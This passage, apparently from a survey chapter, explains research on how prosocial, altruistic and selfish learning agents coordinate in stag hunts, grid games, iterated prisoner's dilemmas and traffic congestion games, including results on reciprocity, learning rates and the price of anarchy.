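Peysakhovich and Lerer next placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. On a star network, with one agent in the centre and the others connected only to it, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. The results differ because an outer agent on the star has only one neighbour, so it should hunt if the centre does. In the full network each agent has four neighbours, and one reliable hunter isn't enough for a selfish agent that should hunt only if more than three quarters of its neighbours do.

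Prosociality helped least in a "weak-link" game. Each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received the lowest effort in the group times a multiplier A, minus its own effort. Every level of effort is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and the highest is best for everyone. Even when all five players were prosocial and A was high, they coordinated poorly on the highest effort.

A short calculation suggests why. One more unit of effort helps only if everyone else is already working harder. Let q be the probability of that. A selfish player gains from the extra unit if q is above 1/A, and a prosocial player that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group average gains if q is above 0.6/A. But if the other four choose at random, the probability that all of them choose 5 is 1 in 1,296. The prosocial objective lowers the required probability by 40 percent, which makes little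 difference when the actual probability is that small.

### Grid games and Pong

In a matrix game, an agent can hunt by choosing one action. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested four games in which the agents had to learn a long sequence of moves. The first three used a 5 by 5 grid.

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** A plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A stag gives 5 points to each agent if both reach it together, and a penalty to an agent that meets it alone. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
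- **Harvest.** A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to *both* agents, but an agent that waits may lose the plant to a less patient partner.
- **Escalation.** Both agents get 1 point each time they step together onto a lit square. If one breaks the streak, the *other* pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.
- **Escalation Pong.** Both agents get 1 point for every hit. If one misses, the other pays a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far.

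Unlike the cooperative version in the previous section, Escalation Pong rewards hits directly. The agents learned to play it from the screen over 380,000 games. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, and 500,000 in Escalation.

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared pairs with no, one or two prosocial agents and measured the original reward of the agent the designer controls. In general, higher penalties reduced coordination and prosocial preferences increased it. Payoffs varied smoothly with risk and prosociality in the two Escalation games, where agents can learn to cooperate for slightly longer. In Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, agents tended to cooperate either throughout or not at all. Prosociality helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk.

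A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Random early play in Harvest often leads an agent to pick a mature plant, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent that the stag chases usually meets it alone and learns to avoid it, even if the agent is prosocial. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt to spare its partner the penalty. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to reach it together by chance.

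In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learners without social preferences failed to cooperate on a 4 by 4 grid even when they started near the stag, while learners with such preferences succeeded.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) obtained a less favourable result in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. They raised the reward for the safe food in Markov Stag Hunt from 1 to 2 and trained both agents on the sum of their rewards, but the agents did not find the best strategy. The paper's own method found it consistently over three runs. It trained pairs of agents under many randomly altered reward functions, chose the pair that did best in the original game, and trained that pair further in the original game.

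Tang and colleagues also used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players grow by eating smaller cells, including each other's. In the version without a penalty for lost mass, ordinary training gave an average reward of 3.3. Removing the bonus for eating the partner during training raised the average to 6.0 with individual rewards and 5.1 with shared ones.

### Risk without exploitation

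The argument for making one agent prosocial depends on whether its partner then gains by cooperating. Once the prosocial agent hunts reliably, a selfish partner earns 4 by hunting and 3 by foraging, so it will hunt if it learns at all. Both then receive 4, with no loss in total payoff or equality. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner earns more by defecting against a reliable cooperator, so the prosocial agent remains exploited.

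The prosocial agent still loses out while its partner learns. In the worked example, it gets 3 less than it would from foraging each time it hunts alone and 1 more each time both hunt, so it needs three joint hunts to make up for one lone hunt. The theorem leaves out this loss because it concerns payoffs after learning has settled. If the partner never adapts, the agent never recovers the loss, and Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that a selfish agent does better in that case. An agent that values both rewards equally would at least stop hunting once it believed the probability of its partner hunting was below 3/8, but a selfless one would have no reason of its own to stop.

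They also note that when an agent has little influence over its partner's reward, including that reward in its objective mostly adds noise and may slow learning.

*Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2020) describes cooperation in the stag hunt as risky but not costly. In the experiment, 436 people played a stag hunt and then chose whether to give someone else an extra 10 cents at no cost to themselves. When the instructions labelled giving "unfair", 73 percent of those who gave anyway had hunted the stag, compared with 59 percent of those who did not give. When the instructions labelled giving "generous", this difference did not appear. This is modest evidence that people who care about the total payoff are more willing to hunt the stag.

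### Other influences on equilibrium selection

Research from 2026 limits Peysakhovich and Lerer's result more than it confirms it. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows that altruism can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem with two equilibria. This happens when a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting against a cooperator. If an agent in the worked example received 5 instead of 3 for foraging while its partner hunted, two selfish agents would face a prisoner's dilemma, while two agents that valued the sum of their payoffs would face a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/4. Hashidate also proves that when each player's altruism is private, full cooperation and full defection can both be equilibria, even if the players have the same accurate beliefs about how common altruism is. Benevolence therefore makes cooperation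 possible, but the players must still expect each other to cooperate.

Learners can also stop hunting together after they have learned to do so. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which a partner still tries random actions, and these lead a learner near its threshold to stop hunting. With the paper's payoffs of 5 for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −5 for hunting alone, a selfish learner stops hunting if its partner forages more than 30 percent of the time. By Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, an agent at α = 0.5 would keep hunting even if its partner foraged up to 65 percent of the time.

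Ganguly and colleagues instead shrink the learner's updates for hunting while the partner is unpredictable, and argue that this makes prosocial objectives unnecessary. Their learner hunted almost all the time against a randomly varying partner, while a standard selfish learner hunted about 63 percent of the time. However, they did not test a prosocial learner. It is also unclear whether more hunting was better in this test, because hunting would earn 0 on average and foraging 2 if the partner hunted about half the time.

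An agent's attitude to risk can also affect which equilibrium it learns. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that making learners more risk-seeking shifts their long-run behaviour from the safe equilibrium to the one with the higher payoff. In the 9 by 9 grid stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), highly risk-averse learners settled on hares and less risk-averse ones on stags. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) made joint hunting more likely by having each learner take account of how its partner was learning.

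None of these experiments varied how prosocial the agents were, so they don't directly test the 2017 result. They do show that a prosocial objective isn't the only way to widen the range of starting points from which agents learn to hunt together. Wang and colleagues kept the agents selfish but let each give the other 10 points of its own reward during training, which makes hunting less risky for the recipient. Joint hunting rose from 0 to 19.0 percent of runs at the highest risk and from 8.6 to 21.4 percent at medium risk, but fell slightly at the lowest, from 25.4 to 22.0 percent. In a single-round game a selfish agent always does better by keeping its points, so the gifts disappear once learning has settled.

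## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in populations that differ in motive or learning speed

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player exploits a reliable cooperator. Repeating the game can change this, because each player can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds. A selfish player may then lose more in later rounds than it immediately gains from defecting.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It had the highest average score in an early computer tournament, although it was the simplest strategy entered. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, however, they take turns defecting until another accident happens. Generous tit-for-tat also returns every act of cooperation, but after the partner defects it still cooperates with some fixed probability, which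 lets the pair return to cooperating.

### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

As in the earlier example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. After every round there is a 90 percent chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the first player's expected total payoff.

| First player / second player | Plays tit-for-tat | Always defects |
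|---|---|---|
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 13 | 10 |

These totals fit Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a generalised stag hunt, with tit-for-tat corresponding to hunting the stag. If the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection, a selfish player should choose tit-for-tat whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 18 chance that its partner will too. The risk is small because tit-for-tat loses only one round to a constant defector.

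The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it, so neither could lose anything by defecting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The chance of another round must also be high enough. With these payoffs, defecting against tit-for-tat stops being profitable once that chance exceeds 1/3.

Learning agents rarely choose between two complete strategies. They usually adjust how often they cooperate in each situation, and defecting brings an immediate gain. The repeated game also has many equilibria. By the folk theorem, if the game lasts long enough, nearly any payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone can arise in some equilibrium. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the agents learn.

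### Two learners without a stable solution

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. Every learner they tested found the best way to play against tit-for-tat. When two Q-learners played each other, they found no stable solution because each was adapting to an opponent that was also changing. Neither started with knowledge of the game that might have steered it towards cooperation.

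The learners differed in how many past rounds they could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can retain information from much earlier rounds. All had difficulty when their opponent was also learning, but those that saw more past rounds, used tables and explored for longer did best.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that two Q-learners can settle on cooperation under suitable conditions. Each player remembers only the previous round. Both start by always defecting, but with an optimistic estimate of what they would get by cooperating after a joint defection. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defecting drops below their estimate for cooperating, so both try cooperation. They defect again in the next round, and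 this pattern repeats until their estimate for defecting after joint cooperation has fallen too.

The players end up playing a strategy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, Pavlov can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor γ is greater than 1/2.

The proof covers a player facing a copy of itself, where both use the same table of estimates. After a round in which their moves match, their next moves normally match too, so they mostly compare joint cooperation with joint defection. Sandholm and Crites's players learned separately, so each could discover what it gained by defecting alone.

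### Nine motives in one population

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) placed agents with different motives in the same population. They used the payoffs above and nine types of agent, most of them based on ideas from moral philosophy. In the table, r₁ is the agent's own payoff and r₂ is its partner's.

| Type | Reward the agent learns from | What it usually learned to do |
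|---|---|---|
| Selfish | r₁ | Defect |
| Utilitarian | r₁ + r₂ | Cooperate |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game, otherwise 0 | Cooperate |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Cooperate |
| Equality | 1 − \|r₁ − r₂\| / (r₁ + r₂) | Varied with the population |
| Anti-utilitarian | −(r₁ + r₂) | Defect |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game, otherwise 0 | Defect, though not always |
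| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 | Defect |
| Inequality | \|r₁ − r₂\| / (r₁ + r₂) | Varied with the population |

Tennant and colleagues describe the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and equality agents as prosocial. Of these, only the utilitarian puts a positive weight on its partner's reward (w = 1). The kindness and deontological agents are rewarded for their own conduct, whatever happens to the partner. The equality agent values joint defection as highly as joint cooperation, since both give the players equal payoffs. Unlike the competitive agents discussed earlier, the anti-utilitarian also puts a negative weight on its own payoff.

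Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types, which gives nine possible populations. Training lasted 30,000 episodes. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of each of the 15 others, chose one of them as a partner, and played a single round with it. An agent that many others chose therefore played many rounds. The partner's last move might have been against another agent, so agents responded to a partner's reputation more than to their own history with it.

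Each agent had one deep Q-network for choosing partners and another for playing. It chose partners at random 10 percent of the time and moves at random 5 percent of the time. The results are averages over 20 runs.

### When cooperative agents choose defectors

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or a kindness majority, at about 70 percent by the end of training. The utilitarians were slower to learn to cooperate. The kindness population reached 70 percent early, dropped to about 60 percent around episode 9,000, and then recovered. Cooperation was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority, where most games ended in joint defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

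With a deontological majority, cooperation settled at about 60 percent, although the deontological agents learned very early to cooperate almost all the time. Populations with a utilitarian, kindness or deontological majority each contain a total of ten agents from these three types, all of which nearly always cooperate. The lower cooperation rate with a deontological majority must therefore come largely from which agents played each other.

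Deontological agents preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners. Their only nonzero reward is a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time. An agent that sometimes moves at random will occasionally incur this penalty with a cooperative partner, but never with one that has just defected. Choosing defectors was therefore the safest way to avoid the penalty, but those partners exploited the deontological agents.

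The rule would have allowed the deontological agents to defect in return, as tit-for-tat does, but did not reward them for it. They earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, while the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs in this population. Prosocial agents in general earned less than selfish and antisocial ones.

Tennant and colleagues also recorded the lower of the two payoffs in each game. It averaged around 1.5 in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority and was also among the highest with an equality majority. In the other populations it was between 0.5 and 1.0. Equality of payoffs was a less useful measure of success because it was high both where most pairs cooperated and where most defected.

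In an earlier experiment by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), letting agents choose their partners was enough to produce cooperation among selfish learners. Selfish agents prefer cooperative partners, so an agent that cooperates is chosen for more games. This incentive weakens in a mixed population if some agents seek out defectors. In the population with a selfish majority, for instance, most other types chose selfish agents about as often as they chose anyone else, even though selfish agents defected frequently.

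The results apply to these reward functions and to populations in which one type makes up half the agents. Tennant and colleagues did not run the same mixtures with random pairing, so it is unclear how much partner choice helped or harmed cooperation overall. The explanation for the deontological agents is still convincing, because their choice of partners matches the incentives in their reward function. A small change, such as a reward for playing with cooperators, might remove the problem, but Tennant and colleagues did not test one.

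### How much reciprocity a selfish agent needs from its partner

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, made every agent selfish and varied only how fast each one learned. Their agents use reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's previous move. Such a strategy consists of two probabilities:

- **Reciprocity, p**, is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated.
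- **Forgiveness, q**, is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected.

Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and a value of q between 0 and 1. The difference r = p − q is the degree of reciprocity, which measures how strongly an agent responds to its partner's behaviour. It is zero both for an agent that always cooperates and for one that always defects. (In the rest of this section, r stands for this difference and not for a reward.)

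Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a benefit b. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Agent 1's average payoff is then b·x₂ − c·x₁. Agent 2 cooperates with probability p₂ after agent 1 cooperates and q₂ after agent 1 defects, so

x₂ = p₂·x₁ + q₂·(1 − x₁) = q₂ + r₂·x₁.

Putting this into agent 1's payoff gives

payoff₁ = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁.

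Each extra unit of cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by the cost c and raises it by b·r₂, where b is the benefit and r₂ is the partner's degree of reciprocity. Cooperating more therefore increases agent 1's payoff only if r₂ exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 when c = 0.5 and b = 1.

| Partner | p | q | Degree of reciprocity | Payoff from always cooperating | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
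| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mostly reciprocal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Very forgiving | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mostly reciprocal partner and the very forgiving partner treat a cooperator equally well, but only the mostly reciprocal one makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. The very forgiving partner cooperates so often after a defection that a selfish agent earns a higher payoff by defecting. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.5 is as forgiving as a fully reciprocal strategy can be before defection earns the higher payoff.

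### Equal and unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents, each starting with random values of p and q. They kept both values between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes. At every step, each agent played all the others and then changed p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest. Its learning rate set the size of the change.

When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection, with payoffs close to zero. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, keeping the average at 0.2, the population moved to generous tit-for-tat with p = 0.999 and q close to 0.499. Two agents using this strategy each earn 0.499 per round, almost as much as two that always cooperate.

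Only about one in eight random strategies has a degree of reciprocity above 0.5, so at first every agent gains by cooperating less, and both p and q fall. Fast learners soon defect nearly all the time, while slow learners have hardly changed their strategies.

This delay preserves the slow learners' reciprocity. Once most of the population defects, an agent rarely meets cooperation, so its payoff depends mostly on how it responds to defection. Against constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity, and ends up close to tit-for-tat. If all agents learn at the same speed, those with high reciprocity lose more of it in the early period, when p and q are falling together.

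**No agent forgives.** For a time, every agent has the minimum q, and the agents differ only in p. The population with unequal rates now has more constant defectors and lower average reciprocity than the other, but its most reciprocal agents have a higher p.

A few highly reciprocal agents can outweigh many defectors because two agents close to tit-for-tat keep cooperating for a long time once either cooperates by chance, and a slight increase in p makes these runs much longer. In the formula for the payoff's slope, this effect appears as the factor 1/(1 − r₁r₂)², which is about 4 for two agents with a degree of reciprocity of 0.7 and about 2,500 for two at 0.99.

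Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this point to test whether they still mattered. The population that had reached this point with unequal rates still developed generous tit-for-tat when they gave all its agents the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had reached it with equal rates still ended in defection when they made its rates unequal. This is good evidence that unequal rates promote cooperation by preserving reciprocity during the collapse.

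**Cooperation returns.** The agents near tit-for-tat gain by raising p further, and as they do, the others start to gain from cooperating. When enough partners are above the threshold, agents also gain from forgiveness, because it gives a reciprocal partner more cooperation to return. By step 5,800, all agents had the maximum p, and q averaged 0.41.

The population approaches generous tit-for-tat. Forgiveness keeps rising until some agents can profit by defecting more. The rest then become slightly less forgiving, and most of the defectors return to cooperating. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 agents still had a p of only 0.68. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a sample of 125 agents and learning rates 100 times as high, and the sample slowly approached generous tit-for-tat. Models in which agents copy successful strategies tend instead to cycle between cooperation and defection.

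### What is proved and what is simulated

Wolfe and Plotkin have no general proof that a population with unequal learning rates will reach cooperation. They proved conditions under which a population without forgiveness must move to constant defection or to tit-for-tat, but the tit-for-tat result assumes that the agents remain unforgiving, and they would actually start to forgive before reaching it. Neither simulated population met either condition when forgiveness first reached its minimum. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, and from then on it was certain to move to constant defection. The population with unequal rates began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat.

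They also proved that once every agent has the maximum p, generous tit-for-tat is the only point at which no agent gains by changing q. With a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1, this strategy gives every partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. An agent neither gains nor loses by leaving it, so a small disturbance can start the population moving away from it.

A third proof covers such disturbances when all agents have the same learning rate, no higher than 0.25 for these payoffs. If they all shift from generous tit-for-tat to the same slightly more forgiving strategy, they can never return, because every agent now faces partners just below the threshold. In a simulation with 250 agents, raising every agent's q by one millionth started a collapse. The population with unequal learning rates was also destabilised, but it recovered.

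When the researchers instead moved a random group of agents by different amounts, populations with unequal learning rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while populations with equal rates never recovered. The proof does not cover this kind of disturbance.

Cooperation also appeared in simulations with other numbers of agents and other payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 populations at each setting, with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. A higher ratio of benefit to cost made cooperation more common. A wider spread of learning rates allowed cooperation at lower ratios, though at some ratios no spread was enough. With 1,000 agents, nearly all populations at a given setting had the same outcome. With 10 agents, the outcomes were mixed, probably because the starting strategies of so few agents vary a lot by chance.

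### Other ways to preserve reciprocity

When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update, a population with equal learning rates also came close to generous tit-for-tat, so unequal rates are not essential for cooperation. With the same kind of noise, 98.9 percent of 1,000 isolated pairs still fell below 5 percent cooperation. Most learning programs have some noise because they estimate their payoffs from limited samples. The collapse at equal rates may therefore be less common in practice than in a simulation where every agent calculates the best direction for its update exactly. However, Wolfe and Plotkin did not test agents that sample only some of their opponents.

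Changing partners can have a similar effect. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) studied 1,000 selfish learners with equal learning rates. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. Each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average, after which both agents adjusted their strategies. Agents that always had the same partner ended with an average payoff only slightly above 1. When the researchers drew new pairs from the whole population before each encounter, the average first fell and then rose to 3, which means everyone had learned to cooperate.

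In another version of the game, two players did best by taking turns defecting, and the agents with changing partners learned to do this. However, moderately small groups did not reliably produce good results.

Both models simplify their agents. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents ignore their own previous move, so they cannot use Pavlov, which depends on both players' previous moves. McAvoy and colleagues allowed such strategies. Both studies mostly give agents the exact direction in which their payoff rises, although McAvoy and colleagues obtained similar results when agents tried nearby strategies and kept any that raised their payoff.

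### Cooperation without benevolence

Every agent in these two models is selfish (w = 0), so learners can reach nearly the best joint outcome without benevolence. They need repeated encounters with no known end, strategies that respond to a partner's earlier behaviour, and a large enough benefit from cooperation relative to its cost. Some agents must also begin with high reciprocity, which slow learners can preserve but not create, and it has to survive the early period when defection earns more.

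Benevolence would make these conditions easier to meet. In a single round, an agent with weight w on its partner's payoff cooperates if w is above c/b, the same threshold that applies to a partner's degree of reciprocity. A selfish agent with a partner at r = 0.6 thus has the same incentive to cooperate as an agent at w = 0.6 in a single round. The two can also be combined. Adding w times the partner's payoff to Wolfe and Plotkin's formula lowers the required degree of reciprocity to

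(c − w·b) / (b − w·c).

With a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1, a weight of 0.25 reduces it from 0.5 to about 0.29. Neither study tested agents that were both benevolent and reciprocal.

An agent's benevolence, however, doesn't give its partner the same incentive to cooperate. In Tennant and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so a selfish agent benefits from cooperating only if its partners' degree of reciprocity is above 1/3. Utilitarian agents cooperate whatever their partner does, so their degree of reciprocity is near zero. The selfish agent in the utilitarian population therefore learned to defect, and its cooperation rate fell to about 10 percent in the second half of training.

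In the population with an equality majority, it cooperated nearly 40 percent of the time and did so for longer. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' cooperation rate of about 40 percent. But defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating against any fixed rate of cooperation, so the rate alone can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that equality agents are rewarded for matching their partner's move, which gives them an incentive to answer cooperation with cooperation.

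## Road traffic with a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers

The utilitarian agents in the previous section cooperated whatever their partners did, which left a selfish partner free to defect. Altruistic drivers face a similar problem. An altruist who avoids a busy road makes it faster for the drivers still on it, but the faster road may attract selfish drivers who would otherwise have taken another route. Whether the detour lowers the total delay depends on which other roads exist and who can use them.

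Most of the evidence consists of proofs about congestion games. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. An "atomic" game has a finite number of players, each of whom noticeably affects the delays. A "nonatomic" game treats traffic as a continuous flow in which no single driver affects the delays.

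The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay. In this section, an altruist minimises the total delay of all drivers, including its own. This is the earlier objective with w = 1, applied to the sum of the other drivers' delays.

### Two roads

Suppose that everyone drives between the same two places and can take either of two roads. One always has a delay of 1. The other has a delay of x, where x is the share of drivers on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, because its delay is never above 1, and so they all end up with a delay of 1. If a share x takes the second road, the average delay is

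x·x + (1 − x)·1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. This example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, give 4/3 as the limit for every nonatomic network with linear delays, so no larger network of this kind is worse than these two roads.

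An altruist judges a road by how much its own presence adds to the total. On a road with delay ℓ(x), that is

ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x).

The first term is the driver's own delay, and the second is the extra delay the driver causes everyone else on the road. For the variable road the sum is 2x, so altruists avoid it when x is above 1/2.

If a quarter of the drivers are altruists, they take the road with constant delay and the selfish drivers take the other, where the delay falls to 3/4. The average delay is (3/4)² + 1/4 = 13/16. The altruists still have a delay of 1, as they did when everyone was selfish, so only the selfish drivers gain. Once half the drivers are altruists, the average delay reaches 3/4, and adding more altruists does not change it.

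A weaker form of altruism also helps if everyone has it. When each driver puts weight w on the others' delays, the share of drivers on the variable road is 1/(1 + w). A weight of only 1/9 lowers the average delay from 1 to 0.91.

Cheng and Jiang show that drivers can save as much time without caring about each other, if they tolerate slightly slower routes. Their example joins ten copies of the two-road network end to end, so a selfish trip takes 10. A navigation app could instead send each tenth of the drivers onto the constant road in a different stage. Every trip would then take 9.1, which is 9 percent less than before and about 1 percent more than the fastest available route, which would take 9. On general networks with linear delays, if drivers have a small tolerance ε, total travel time can fall or rise by about √ε, depending on which routes they take.

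### Players who each pick one resource

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, generalised the two-road result to atomic games in which every player picks one resource from the same list and delays are linear. If a fraction a of the players are altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2a)/(3 − a).

This is 4/3 with no altruists, 1.27 with a quarter, 1.2 with half, and 1 when everyone is an altruist.

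The proof separates the resources that at least one altruist uses from those that only selfish players use. An altruist leaves a resource if moving would lower the total delay, so some optimal arrangement has at least as many players on each of the altruists' resources as the equilibrium does. Overcrowding can therefore occur only on the other resources, where the delay is at most 4/3 of what it could be. The more altruists there are, the smaller the share of the total delay that these resources can account for.

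The bound covers only pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random. Suppose ten players choose among ten identical resources, each with a delay equal to its number of users. The lowest total delay is 10, when each player uses a different resource. If everyone chooses uniformly at random, the expected total is 19. This is an equilibrium even for altruists, because no player can lower the expected total by favouring one resource while the others choose at random. With enough players and resources, the ratio of the expected total to the lowest total gets arbitrarily close to 2, whatever the mix of altruists and selfish players.

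### When altruism keeps a bad arrangement in place

In general linear congestion games, where each player picks a set of resources, altruism makes the worst case worse. If every player puts the same weight w on the others' delays, with w between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w).

The price of anarchy rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for altruists. Caragiannis and colleagues first proved this bound for pure equilibria, and Chen and colleagues extended it to random choices and gave a small example that reaches it.

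The example with altruists has three players, three main roads and three side roads. The delay on a main road is twice the number of players using it, and the delay on a side road equals the number of players using it. Each player can take a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road. The short routes do not overlap. If everyone takes the long route, each main road has two players.

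| Players on their short route | Delays of those players | Delays of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |
| One | 8 | 9, 10 | 27 |
| Two | 5, 6 | 10 | 21 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | – | 9 |

When everyone takes the long route, a selfish player would switch because its own delay would fall from 9 to 8. An altruist has no reason to switch because the total delay would stay at 27. Everyone taking the long route is therefore an equilibrium for altruists but not for selfish players, and its total delay is three times the lowest possible.

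An altruist counts the harm that its move does to others, so it rejects some moves that a selfish player would make. This can keep the group in a bad arrangement, but it also makes good arrangements easier to maintain. Chen and colleagues show that the total in the *best* equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the lowest possible total, a factor that falls from 2 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. As in the stag hunt, altruists have a better equilibrium available but may not reach it.

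Learners that sometimes try other routes would probably escape this particular trap. An altruist loses nothing by trying the short route, and once one has, a second altruist can lower the total from 27 to 21.

The problem is worse in cost-sharing games. Suppose ten players share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, though another that costs 1 would serve them equally well. A selfish player would switch and pay 1. But switching would raise the others' bills by 2 in total, so a player with w = 1/2 is indifferent and may stay. Chen and colleagues prove that with n players the worst equilibrium can cost n/(1 − w) times the minimum, a ratio that grows without limit as w approaches 1.

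The guarantee for linear congestion games is also weaker when players differ. If some players are complete altruists and others are completely selfish, the formula gives an upper limit of 7, though the true worst case may be lower.

### Detours that selfish drivers fill

These results compare each equilibrium with the best possible total. A designer who can make only some drivers altruistic may care more about whether doing so is better than leaving everyone selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) finds that it can be worse, even on three parallel roads.

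With linear delays and equal numbers of altruistic and selfish drivers, Brown's network is as follows.

| Road | Delay | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Everyone |
| 2 | 2x | Everyone |
| 3 | 1 | Selfish drivers only |

If the drivers who cannot use road 3 are also selfish, they take road 2, where half the traffic produces a delay of 1. The other half take road 3, and everyone has a delay of 1. No arrangement has a lower total delay, so altruism could not reduce it.

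Now suppose the drivers who cannot use road 3 become altruists. One who moves from road 2 to road 1 is delayed by an extra 1, but the move slightly speeds up road 2 for the half of the traffic there, which reduces those drivers' combined delay by 1. With everyone else's route fixed, total delay doesn't change, so the altruist is equally willing to move or stay.

But as soon as road 2 becomes slightly faster than road 3, selfish drivers switch from road 3 to road 2 until the delay on road 2 is back to 1, so the altruist's sacrifice saves nobody any time. If all the altruists move to road 1 in this way, they face a delay of 2, the selfish drivers fill road 2 with a delay of 1, and the average delay rises from 1 to 1.5.

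The original arrangement is still an equilibrium because the altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, but Brown's theorem concerns only the worst equilibrium. The harm does not depend on this indifference. If road 1 has a delay of 1.9 instead of 2, the altruists strictly prefer it whenever road 2 carries half the traffic. The bad arrangement is then the only equilibrium, with an average delay of 1.45.

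The altruists mistakenly treat the selfish drivers' routes as fixed. If the altruists all stayed on road 2, the selfish drivers would have no reason to join them, and the average would remain 1. An altruistic fleet that anticipated how others would react could therefore avoid the damage.

### How much harm is possible

Brown measures the harm by the "perversity index", the total delay in the worst equilibrium with altruists divided by the total when everyone is selfish, for the worst network of a given kind. The theorem makes these assumptions:

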